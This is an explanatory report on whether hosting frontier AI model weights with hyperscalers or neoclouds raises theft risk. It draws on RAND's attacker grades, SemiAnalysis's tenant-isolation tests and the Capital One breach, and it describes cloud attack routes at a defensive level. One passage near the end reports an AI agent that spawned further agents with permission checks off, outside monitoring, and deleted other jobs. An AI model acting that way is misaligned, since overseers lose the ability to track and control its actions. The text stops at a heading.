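# Does Hosting Frontier AI Model Weights on Large Clouds Raise or Lower the Risk of Theft?

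## Where the weights sit, who might steal them, and what cloud hosting is compared with

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, do most of their computing on machines that belong to other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A computer needs the weights in its memory to answer a user's question, so copies of a frontier model (one among the most capable of its time) sit in buildings that the developer neither owns nor guards.

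Hosting weights on a large cloud could make theft easier or harder. A large cloud company employs far more security specialists than an AI developer does, but using its servers also exposes the weights to its employees, its other customers and flaws in its software. Which effect is larger depends on where the developer would otherwise keep the weights and on who is trying to steal them.

### What one copy is worth

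Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND argues for guarding the weights above everything else because they combine all the expensive inputs to a model: computing, data and research. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief who has the weights avoids those training costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and might infer it from the structure of the weights. The prices are old, but running a model still costs very little compared with making one.

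A thief needs only one copy of the weights, because the developer cannot recall it or switch it off. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. The filters, account checks and misuse monitoring that surround a commercial model run on the developer's servers and do not apply to a stolen copy. The model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but anyone who holds them can train the model further until that tendency fades.

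A thief has to copy more or less all of the weights, since a model with large parts missing produces nonsense. This helps the defender somewhat. Frontier weights already ran to terabytes in 2024, and RAND expected their growing size to make theft easier to spot or prevent. Transferring one terabyte takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, but about nine days at ten megabits per second. This difference explains the interest in egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a system in a given time.

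### The path of a copy through rented machines

A cloud provider rents out computers to customers, called tenants. Many tenants share a data centre and sometimes a single machine, so the provider maintains barriers, known as tenant isolation, that keep one tenant from reaching another's data. The largest providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. AI-focused clouds, or neoclouds, are newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Both kinds of provider have a control plane, the central systems that create machines, grant access and manage encryption keys. An attacker who takes over a control plane may not need to break into individual machines, because the control plane gives access to many of them.

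Developers do not publish their full set-ups, but training in a hyperscaler's data centre usually works as follows. The weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and the training program periodically saves a snapshot to storage so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. The provider owns the chips, the disks and the building. The developer writes the training program and decides which of its own staff can log in. That program runs on software that the provider controls, including the control plane and the layer that divides machines between tenants. Late snapshots are nearly as good as the finished model, so they are worth stealing well before release.

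The finished weights then go into the provider's storage service. They are encrypted on disk, and the key is usually kept in a key-management service that the provider runs and the developer configures. Both the developer and the provider can expose the weights at this stage, the developer by granting access to the wrong account and the provider through a flaw in its storage service. The developer's researchers also load the weights to test and refine the model, so its own staff and code handle them every day.

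The developer then transfers the weights to serve customers in another region or on another company's cloud. Its software sends the files over an encrypted connection and often rearranges them for a different make of chip. If the destination is a second cloud, that cloud's provider owns the disks and its control plane governs access to them, so the first provider's security no longer protects that copy.

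Last, a server reads the file, decrypts it and loads it into the memory of the chips that will answer users. A frontier model is too large for one chip, so each complete copy is split across a group of chips. The developer loads as many copies as demand requires. Encryption on disk doesn't protect the weights at this point, because an ordinary chip can calculate only with decrypted numbers. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data sealed off even while in use, could protect them. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it would be a major improvement, though RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024.

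Who controls the software at this last step depends on how the developer sells the model. The developer runs it on rented machines when customers buy directly, while Amazon runs it when they buy through Amazon Bedrock, its marketplace for AI models. Either way, the customer receives text and never the weights. Broadly, the cloud provider is responsible for the buildings, hardware and control plane, and the developer is responsible for its own accounts, code and staff.

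It can be hard even to tell who owns the machine. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the financial commentator capefearadvisors used several companies' filings to piece together the structure of a financing vehicle that bought Google's chips, leases them back to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt. Legal title probably matters little for theft, because a lender has no login. The people to worry about are those with physical or administrative access to the machine.

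### Grading the attackers

Whether someone could steal the weights depends on who is trying. RAND sorts attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each level should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research secrets, reprints both scales unchanged.

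| Attacker | Resources for one operation | Typical examples | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1: likely to stop these attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; strong groups on a low-priority target | SL2: likely to stop most |
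| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely to stop these operations |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many intelligence agencies; leading states can run over 100 such operations a year | SL4: likely to stop most |
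| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

RAND deliberately used weaker wording towards the bottom of the table. In 2024 it said that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

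The scales rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security officials, senior staff at frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats, and combined the interviews with published cases. It identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. RAND included a vector if it found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for unpublicised attacks. The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector it blocks, then adjusted the levels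 in further rounds with the experts.

Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for states. A company well prepared for criminals may therefore have no defence against some attacks an intelligence service can carry out. States also stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws the defender does not yet know about.

These grades can be trusted a good deal at the lower end, because the experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require and what weaker attackers can manage. They disagreed widely about the upper end. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker in the world, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND wrote for AI developers and listed measures for them to take. Its levels provide a common scale for attackers and defences, but they don't rate Amazon against a private data centre.

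### Has anyone done it?

No theft of a frontier developer's closed weights appears to be publicly known as of early December 2026. The nearest cases are leaks, and RAND counts one clear and one debatable case of a leading model being leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into a cloud.

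Recent headlines about "stolen" models mostly concern distillation, which means sending a model many questions and training another model on the answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) covers a September warning by American agencies that six firms based in China had extracted capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. RAND includes distillation among its attack vectors because the resulting model can mimic the original. But the copier never gets access to the weights, and the method works equally well wherever they are stored, so it has little bearing on the choice of host.

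The lack of a known theft is fairly good evidence that no thief has published or openly sold a closed frontier model. It is much weaker evidence that no spies have stolen one, because an intelligence service that held a copy would have good reason to keep it secret. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted added that the vast majority of top-grade state attacks they knew of had never become public.

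### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Claude's hosting is the best documented because Anthropic filed a prospectus, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October for its stock-market listing. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that it has deals for up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX through 2029. Anthropic's own software divides the work among the clouds and four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and the graphics processors of Nvidia and AMD. A chip can serve only a model whose weights it holds, so Anthropic must keep complete copies of its weights with every supplier that serves Claude.

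These ties will last. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the amended prospectus commits Anthropic to paying at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it leaves the capacity unused. In April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for several gigawatts of additional TPU capacity from 2027.

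Anthropic also rents from smaller companies, some of them very new. In August 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a six-year contract with Volta. The same month, *Reports* (Kobie, 2026) described a six-year deal, reportedly worth $45 billion, for 460 megawatts from Nscale, a British AI-focused cloud. CoreWeave, an older AI-focused cloud, has a multi-year deal with Anthropic that capefearadvisors puts at $6.8 billion. SpaceX is harder to classify because it rents out Nvidia chips much as these companies do but also develops Grok, a competitor to Claude.

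Anthropic also has sites that it calls its own. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion programme of custom data centres in Texas and New York with the infrastructure company Fluidstack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) called it the first major build-out that the developer had taken on directly instead of through cloud partners. The prospectus also describes a strategy called Anthropic Direct. Forlini explains that partner companies find the land and power and manage the data centres day to day, while Anthropic leases the capacity for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. In one such partnership, dating from August 2026, funds managed by Macquarie and the Singaporean investor GIC will own a new platform that builds, operates and leases data centres to Anthropic (Macquarie, 2026). A data centre that Anthropic calls its own can therefore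 belong to another company and be run by that company's or a third party's employees, though using it does avoid the hyperscaler's control plane and other tenants.

OpenAI has moved from one cloud host to several. In 2023 it told VentureBeat that Microsoft was its technology partner and that it offered its most capable models to outsiders only through an API, which takes requests and returns answers, to keep the weights under control. Microsoft remained its exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI had also signed contracts for computing capacity with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon.

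Google trains and serves its Gemini models mainly in its own data centres, on chips it designs, and rents the same kind of chips to Anthropic. It therefore runs machines that hold its own weights and machines that hold a rival's.

Contracts and filings show who has sold capacity to whom, but none of this evidence shows which weights are on which machines. A developer might serve its newest model from two or three suppliers and use the others for research or smaller models, and an outsider would have no way to tell.

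### Four ways to host a model

Four arrangements are worth comparing.

- The developer's own data centre, where the developer or a contractor under its direction administers every machine that holds the weights, and no other tenant shares them. The land, the building and even the chips may belong to someone else.
- One hyperscaler, which holds every copy under a single control plane. OpenAI's years with Microsoft came close to this.
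- Several hyperscalers, each with a complete copy, its own control plane and its own staff. Claude's main hosting works this way.
- An AI-focused cloud, which has a control plane and other tenants as a hyperscaler does, but a shorter history and a smaller company behind it.

Google's treatment of Gemini belongs under the first heading, but it is a poor guide to what other developers could achieve there, because Google had run one of the world's largest computer networks for many years before it trained a frontier model. A developer that left the cloud now would start with very little of that experience.

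In practice, developers mix the four, and Anthropic uses at least three of them at once. They therefore usually have to decide whether another copy with another host is worth the added risk, rather than whether to use a cloud at all.

A developer that judges cloud hosting too risky cannot easily move its weights to its own buildings. Many corporate customers keep their data with one hyperscaler and want to buy AI there too. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that more than 100,000 customers run Claude on Amazon Bedrock, and it also sells through Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A developer that withdrew its weights from a cloud marketplace would have to stop selling there. It would still owe the minimum payments, and it would have to find scarce chips elsewhere. It has more freedom with a model that it has not yet put on sale. Marketplace customers don't yet need access to that model, so the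 developer can keep it with a single host or in its own building until release.

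## What a large provider's security organisation adds

The best argument for a hyperscaler is that it can spread fixed security costs over more machines. Some protections cost roughly the same whether they cover a thousand machines or a million, so a company with millions of machines can afford protections that a small one cannot. For example, staffing one intrusion-monitoring position around the clock takes 168 hours a week. That requires more than four full-time people, even before allowing for illness and holidays, and a monitoring team needs several such positions.

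### Protections with a high fixed cost

A large provider's size helps least with physical security. Guards, cameras, locked cages and rules for destroying old disks stop a thief who wants to carry out a drive or plug a device into a server. Most of the cost arises separately at each site, and a small company that rents space in a shared data centre gets the landlord's guards with the lease. For a developer that leases whole data centres, as Anthropic does, these measures would be a minor expense.

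A custom security chip is harder for a young company to match. Before a server loads its operating system, it runs firmware, which is low-level software stored on the machine's circuit boards. An attacker may alter the firmware in the factory, in transit or during an earlier rental, and wiping the disks does not remove the change. At start-up, the chip checks that the firmware carries the provider's digital signature, and blocks the machine or raises an alarm if it doesn't. Google puts its own chip, Titan, in its servers. A young company would instead buy servers with a standard security chip. It would then need engineers to keep a list of approved firmware for every component and investigate each mismatch.

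Round-the-clock monitoring helps catch an intruder who is already inside. Software records logins, commands and data transfers, and analysts investigate the unusual ones. A thief who copies the weights slowly to avoid attention may need days, which gives the analysts time to act. A small company can hire an outside monitoring firm, but then one more company can see its records.

Threat intelligence is knowledge of the tools, internet addresses and habits of particular attackers. Large providers can gather more of it because they see attacks on many customers. A provider that catches an intelligence service attacking one customer can search for the same traces across all the others. A developer running its own data centre sees only the attacks on itself. It can buy reports and receive government warnings, but these usually arrive later and with less detail.

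Rapid patching protects against attackers who use known flaws, including most attackers with few resources. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw to attackers, so every unpatched machine becomes easier to attack that day. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) is a report on AI-focused clouds, or neoclouds, from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centres. It found that only a handful of the neoclouds tested had an automated system for following security bulletins, while the rest mostly patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. The top cloud providers send out patches through the same system that sets up new clusters. A smaller company can easily get early warning of some flaws through an Nvidia programme that notifies cloud providers before Nvidia publishes them, but it still has to build the machinery for updating thousands of busy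 servers without disrupting customers' work.

For a developer as rich as Anthropic, then, the obstacle is mostly a lack of people and time. The research firm Omdia studied 50 neoclouds and found that 43% were looking for network engineers and security specialists to fill urgent gaps (BizTechReports, 2026). Neoclouds are also short of cash. CoreWeave, one of the largest, earned $207 million from its operations in the third quarter of 2026 but owed $846 million in net interest (Scott, 2026, *Reliability Tests Crown CoreWeave*).

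### What the bounty figures measure

Large providers also pay bounties to outsiders who find zero-days in their own software and report them privately. A young company running such a programme must fund the bounties, promise not to sue the researchers, and employ enough engineers to sort real reports from worthless ones and fix the flaws.

Bug bounties are one of the few parts of this effort with published figures. Google's programme for cloud flaws paid out $3,574,399 in a year, according to a figure from Google's website cited by the Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank. The programme received 1,774 reports from 143 researchers in 2025 (SecurityWeek, *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*). An invitation-only event in California in June 2025 produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards (Google, *VRP 2025 Year in Review*).

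Microsoft's totals are larger but cover all its products. Microsoft (2025) announced that it had awarded $17 million to 344 researchers, who helped it find and fix more than a thousand potential flaws. In the following year, to June 2026, it paid over $20 million to 562 researchers for 2,531 eligible reports, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*.

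These sums measure the effort put into finding flaws, not how many remain. A higher payout can mean that the software has more flaws, that more people are looking, or that the company has widened its rules. Microsoft widened its rules that year to include open-source and other outside code, and AI-assisted reports surged in the second half. The Atlantic Council says cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws they can fix without any action by customers, so outsiders can't compare providers' records.

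The bounty figures also fit the fixed-cost argument poorly. CoreWeave could afford the prize money, since Google's cloud payout is about 0.1% of CoreWeave's $3.66 billion revenue in a single quarter. Yet Together is the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues know to pay bounties, and the others offer at best a contact address. The gap must therefore come from priorities or from a shortage of people to handle the reports. Bounties vary among the hyperscalers too. Google and Microsoft offer top rewards of six figures for cloud flaws, while Nanos and colleagues describe Amazon, which hosts a large share of Claude, as stingy.

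Government approval is a somewhat better guide to security than spending, because someone outside the company has to be satisfied. In September 2026, Amazon's cloud became the first hyperscaler approved to hold data marked NATO Restricted, as Kelly (2026) reports in *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*. That is the lowest of NATO's four classification levels, so the approval is not evidence that Amazon could stop a top-tier state operation.

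### SemiAnalysis's tests of 25 AI-focused clouds

The most direct evidence about smaller providers comes from SemiAnalysis's tests. Between April and July 2026, it extensively tested 32 clusters (groups of linked AI servers) from 25 providers and ran lighter checks on many more. The testers used customer access to compare the installed drivers, firmware and other software with the oldest versions free of known flaws, and to check whether the barriers between tenants were in place. Where something looked wrong, they sometimes built a working attack to show the provider. They discovered no new flaws, and everything they used was already public, in some cases for over three years.

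The worst case involved a provider that ran several tenants under one shared copy of Kubernetes, the software that assigns programs to machines. The documentation for the provider's own tools advised against this. The software was more than two years out of date, and the program that receives instructions on each machine was open to the public internet. Nanos and colleagues found three possible ways to steal other tenants' credentials and run commands on their machines. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account of their own. One of the other tenants was a company that sells answers from openly published models, so its weights were already public. If a closed model had been hosted the same way, anyone who rented a machine there could probably have stolen its weights. That is well within the means of RAND's OC2 attacker, a professional working alone.

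Another provider's monitoring dashboard showed each customer only its own data, but the key the dashboard used could read every customer's logs and performance figures. Those customers included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of the country where the tests took place. The leaked data included project names, chip usage and firewall statistics. It would not have given a thief the weights, but it would have helped the thief find the machines that held them.

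Two providers had misconfigured the private network that links AI servers at high speed. On one, the testers could list 532 machines and other endpoints, with names that revealed other customers, and they stopped there. On the other, they could see 80 machines, most of them not their own. That provider also kept a single key that gave full control of every machine in the cluster.

Containers, which separate programs that share one operating system, failed at several providers. Nvidia had fixed a flaw in its container software in 2025, but the testers could still use it to escape the container and take full control of the virtual machine around it (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others). They credit the virtual machine with limiting the damage, though they did not try to break out of it. Providers that relied on containers alone lacked this second barrier.

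Nanos and colleagues describe cases without saying how many of the 25 failed, and they withhold nearly all the names, so outsiders can't tell whether the smallest providers did worst. They notified every provider that had lent them a cluster and gave each 90 days. All of them fixed the problems, or confirmed in writing that they had, before the deadline. One provider whose flaw exposed the intelligence agency's information needed less than a week, while the one with the shared Kubernetes needed reminders over a few months. Some providers were slow, silent or hostile until SemiAnalysis told their customers and investors. After an earlier round of tests, one provider's marketing team asked twice for a sentence about visible machines to be removed or reworded because it might harm the brand.

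### Whether the tests show that size protects

They show that many AI-focused clouds were open to cheap attacks in mid-2026. Others in the industry have formed the same impression. *Databricks Founder Exposes Security Weaknesses At Major Neoclouds* (Prior, 2026) reports that Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, evaluated several leading neoclouds and trusted only one with customers' work. Wendell wrote that some "top" neoclouds lacked a basic understanding of tenant isolation or physical security. The one he trusted was apparently Nebius, whose cloud Databricks uses.

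The evidence for a comparison with hyperscalers is much weaker, because SemiAnalysis has published no similar account of attacks on them. The closest is an audit of Microsoft's Azure, which passed four version checks that an unnamed lower-rated provider failed completely, but had an Nvidia driver older than the minimum safe version. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, SemiAnalysis' 2025 review of the market, describes Amazon's cluster as annoying to use because its machines had no public internet addresses and its access tokens expired every 24 hours by default. Both measures make attacks harder, because an outsider cannot connect directly to a machine that has no public address, and a stolen token soon stops working. In the worst case described above, removing public addresses would have fixed only one of the weaknesses, leaving the out-of-date software and the shared copy of Kubernetes.

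That complaint is a reason not to read SemiAnalysis's overall ratings as security grades. The September 2026 edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), gave its top rating to CoreWeave and Nebius, placed Google and Oracle a step below, and put Azure below those. Security is one of ten rating categories, which also include price and support. The ratings do suggest that neoclouds vary widely, because of the 77 providers reviewed, only 19 neoclouds earned a medal of any kind.

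The sample has biases in both directions. Providers lent the clusters knowing that SemiAnalysis would test them, so the most careless companies may have stayed away. But one of the providers with a faulty network said it had rushed to hand over the machines before finishing its normal set-up. SemiAnalysis also has commercial interests in this market. It sells research on the industry, and its founder, Dylan Patel, has disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, a company that SemiAnalysis rates and that is one of Anthropic's data-centre partners.

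A bigger difficulty is that frontier developers don't usually rent what SemiAnalysis tested. Nanos and colleagues report that these developers rent bare metal, meaning whole machines with no other tenants, and generally give the neocloud's operators read-only access. Container escapes matter far less in that arrangement, but the shared network and the hardware inside each server still matter. Many AI servers have a network card with its own processor and operating system, which the provider often uses to enforce the barriers between tenants. The testers have checked only a few providers so far, and on at least one machine they found a link from the customer's side into that card. A tenant who tampered with the card could leave changes that survive a complete reinstallation of the server and affect the next tenant.

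On this evidence, weights are clearly less safe from ordinary criminals at an average neocloud than at a hyperscaler. But the case for choosing a hyperscaler over CoreWeave or Nebius is weak if the developer is careful and rents whole machines.

### Two conditions the argument needs

A provider's best protections help only if they cover the machines that hold the weights. Hyperscalers built these protections over many years for ordinary servers, and they are now installing new kinds of AI hardware as fast as they can get it. Azure's results differed between two of its environments. The Atlantic Council warns that the scarcity of AI chips may lead buyers to prioritize quick access over security.

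The machines may not be in the hyperscaler's own buildings. Microsoft rents capacity from two AI-focused clouds, Nebius, at a site in New Jersey, and IREN. Amazon and Google also rent from AI-focused clouds. A developer that chooses a hyperscaler for its security should therefore ask who runs the particular site and whether the hyperscaler's own security chips, monitoring and patching extend there. It should get the answer to the second question written into the contract.

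The other condition is that the provider's defences are planned for attackers as determined as those who want frontier weights. A provider plans for the threats it expects across all its customers, and frontier weights may draw a more determined attacker than that. The budget of an OC5 operation can be hundreds of times what Google pays in cloud bug bounties each year. Hyperscalers have some advantage because they already hold data for governments and banks, and states already attack them, with some success, as their record of breaches shows. Taking on another valuable tenant therefore changes their situation less than it would change a small company's.

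Attackers already appear to be turning to the smaller companies. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, argue that Anthropic's efforts to stop distillation have made targets of neoclouds and companies that run models for others. They list breaches in the preceding few weeks at two AI infrastructure companies, Lightning AI and Fireworks. The Fireworks breach also affected its customers Cursor, Notion and Uber. Neither breach is known to have involved a frontier developer's weights. A young cloud that signs a frontier developer could face much stronger attackers as soon as the deal becomes public, possibly before it has hired the people to deal with them.

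## Which routes to the weights stay with the developer

Even the best cloud provider defends only some of the routes to the weights. Under what cloud companies call "shared responsibility", the provider secures the buildings, hardware and tenant isolation, and the customer secures its own accounts, permissions, code and staff.

What the developer has to secure depends on the service it rents. A developer that rents bare metal installs its own operating system and has to patch it. If it rents virtual machines, the provider looks after the layer underneath them, but the developer is still responsible for everything inside.

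A developer can also require security measures in its contract with a host. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said that outside companies hosting its models must match its own controls, including multi-factor logins, code review by more than one person, audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. That gives Anthropic grounds to complain if a host falls short. But the host's staff still carry out these controls, and Anthropic cannot easily monitor them.

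| Route to the weights | Who defends it on a rented cloud | Effect of moving to the developer's own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen staff passwords or login tokens | Developer | None |
| A bribed, coerced or planted employee of the developer | Developer | None |
| Malicious code in software that the developer's programs depend on | Developer | None |
| A contractor or supplier with too much access | Developer | None |
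| Careless permissions on storage or accounts | Developer, using the provider's tools | Different tools, same kind of mistake |
| A break-in at the data centre | Provider | Developer or its contractor takes over |
| Altered firmware or hardware | Provider | Developer takes over |
| A flaw in the control plane | Provider | Developer needs a smaller control plane of its own |
| A provider insider | Provider | The developer's or contractor's administrators take the insider's place |
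| Another tenant breaking through the isolation | Provider | Disappears, if there are no other tenants |

Leaving the cloud removes only one of these routes completely, the attack from a neighbouring tenant. The developer keeps all its existing duties and takes over the provider's other duties. Anthropic is already taking on some of the provider's duties. In October 2026 it added goals for physical security and platform security to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, because both matter more as it builds data centres and runs more bare-metal servers. It aims to complete a strong majority of its planned security improvements by July 2027.

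Anthropic's threat planning concentrates on the developer's side. Its May 2025 report covers attacks on six targets: employees' devices, suppliers, offices and staff, cloud servers and accounts, the limits placed on an existing login, and the barriers that keep data from leaving. The report includes an attack on a cloud provider only as one example of a supplier attack. This is weak evidence about where the risk lies, because the report describes Anthropic's security programme, not Amazon's.

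### The Capital One theft

The usual example of a cloud customer's failure on sound infrastructure is the theft of credit-card applications that Capital One, an American bank, kept on Amazon's cloud. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), an FBI agent describes how Paige Thompson, a software engineer in Seattle, stole them.

Capital One had misconfigured a firewall, so commands from the internet could reach a server behind it and run there. Thompson's first command obtained the credentials of an account named after the firewall. The second used those credentials to list more than 700 folders in the bank's storage, and the third copied the files that the account had permission to read. Thompson did not need to break Amazon's encryption or its tenant isolation, because the credentials were genuine.

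Thompson copied files on 22 March 2019. Capital One's logs contained clear warning signs. The account listed folders, which it did not normally do, and the requests came through services that hide a user's location. But the bank did not learn of the theft until 17 July, when a stranger emailed to say that its data seemed to be on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) alleges that about 100 million applicants were affected and that Thompson used the same method to steal from more than 30 organisations, all customers of the same cloud. A jury later convicted Thompson of wire fraud and computer intrusions, but not of identity theft.

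Capital One's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined the bank $80 million. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) found that the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud in about 2015. The bank also lacked adequate controls against data loss and did not deal effectively with alerts. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses, and its board failed to hold managers to account for some that the auditors did raise. Capital One neither admitted nor denied these findings.

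Thompson had worked for Amazon's cloud business in 2015 and 2016, but this was probably not an attack by a provider insider. Thompson had left about three years before the attack, and the court documents describe no use of inside access. The scanning tool that found the faulty firewalls examined servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Working at Amazon may well have taught Thompson which mistakes customers tend to make, but many people who never worked there know that too.

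An Amazon spokesman told American Banker for *Capital One systems breached by Seattle woman, U.S. says* that nobody had breached Amazon's systems or exploited a flaw in them. Prosecutors and the OCC also attributed the failures to the customers. But more than 30 customers made the same mistake, so the product probably made it too easy. At the time, Amazon's servers gave temporary credentials to any program on the machine that requested them, so an outsider only had to trick one program into requesting them. In November 2019 Amazon introduced a version that requires an extra step and blocks most tricks of this kind. A provider's choice of defaults therefore has some influence on its customers' mistakes.

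The same attack could work on model weights if a developer let an internet-facing service use an account that can also read the folder where the weights are stored. Encryption on disk would not help much, because the storage service decrypts files for any account with the right permissions. Capital One had replaced some of its customers' Social Security numbers with stand-ins that are useless to a thief, but a developer cannot do this with weights because the model needs the real values to run.

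The attack also took little labor. Prosecutors said Thompson spent hundreds of hours on the scheme, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. That is roughly the effort RAND expects of an OC2 attacker, one capable professional working for several weeks.

### Lapses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers know far more about computing than banks do, but they have had security lapses too. Attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker took details from a forum where employees discussed their work, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in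 April 2023 but did not tell the public, because no customer data had been taken and it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Even so, someone who reads such a forum can learn which employees handle the weights and then try to deceive or bribe them.

Contractors have misused their access at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, after an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic discovered that a few people at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. For about two weeks, the key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. attacksurfaceai, apparently describing the same incident, calls it a breach of Anthropic's systems.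 Anthropic says nobody entered its core networks or took weights. Anthropic's description fits the reported facts better, because an API key lets its holder query a model but not copy its weights.

Another lapse at Anthropic came closer to the weights and involved no outsider. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with "very sensitive resources", and old instructions caused it to start more agents with permission checks switched off. Automatic monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the new agents. Anthropic noticed only because one of the agents deleted many other jobs, according to the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The deletion was probably an accident, but Anthropic cannot confirm this without monitoring records. The commentator thezvi remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that any particular mistake this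 stupid is unlikely, but some mistake of this kind is sure to happen.

None of these incidents is known to have exposed weights. The developers may guard weights much better than internal messages and API keys, or the people involved may not have been looking for weights. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which, and much of it comes from the companies. A different cloud host would not have prevented any of the incidents.

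### Ten controls, and which of them depend on the host

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes ten notable controls that protect its weights, and the August edition lists the same ten. Anthropic designed them mainly against criminals, activists and corporate spies, not the most capable states. Sorting the controls by how much they rely on the host gives a rough idea of what changes when the weights move.

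Four of Anthropic's controls work almost equally well wherever the weights are hosted. Employees' devices run only approved software, which blocks most malware however it arrives. Staff log in with physical security keys that don't work on fake login pages. Only approved devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems containing weights. An employee who wants access to the weights needs a second employee's approval, and the May 2025 report adds that the first employee has to give a reason and that the permission expires automatically. A developer can use all of these controls with any host that accepts logins through the developer's own system, but they don't restrain the host's administrators.

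Five others need the host's tools:

- Storage restrictions stop anyone from writing weights to a location outside Anthropic's security perimeter.
- Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, which limits the use of a stolen session.
- Network segmentation separates sensitive systems from less sensitive ones, so that an intruder in one cannot easily move to another.
- Central monitoring collects logs and flags unusual activity.
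- Network source policies reject sensitive operations that come from outside approved networks, even when the credentials are valid.

On a hyperscaler, a developer can set up most of these controls with services the provider has already built. It has to repeat the work on each cloud, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft use different permission systems. A smaller provider may not offer an equivalent for every control. In its own data centre, the developer would have to build or buy the tools and maintain them.

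At Capital One, a network source policy that accepted the bank's credentials only from its own network would have rejected Thompson's copying commands, which came from outside addresses. Thompson might then have tried to run the commands through the faulty server, which would have been harder to do and easier to notice. This control depends heavily on the host but limits the damage from a developer's mistake, so a good provider can reduce the risk on some routes that the contract leaves with the customer.

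The tenth control, the egress limit, works differently depending on who owns the network, and its value depends on numbers readers can check.

It is hard to tell how completely Anthropic applies the ten because, according to ai.rud.is, it redacted caveats to six of them in the August edition without identifying which six. In May 2025, Anthropic said it still had work to do to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Some exceptions are normal in a company whose researchers need the weights every day, but a single exploitable exception is enough for a thief.

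### What an egress limit buys

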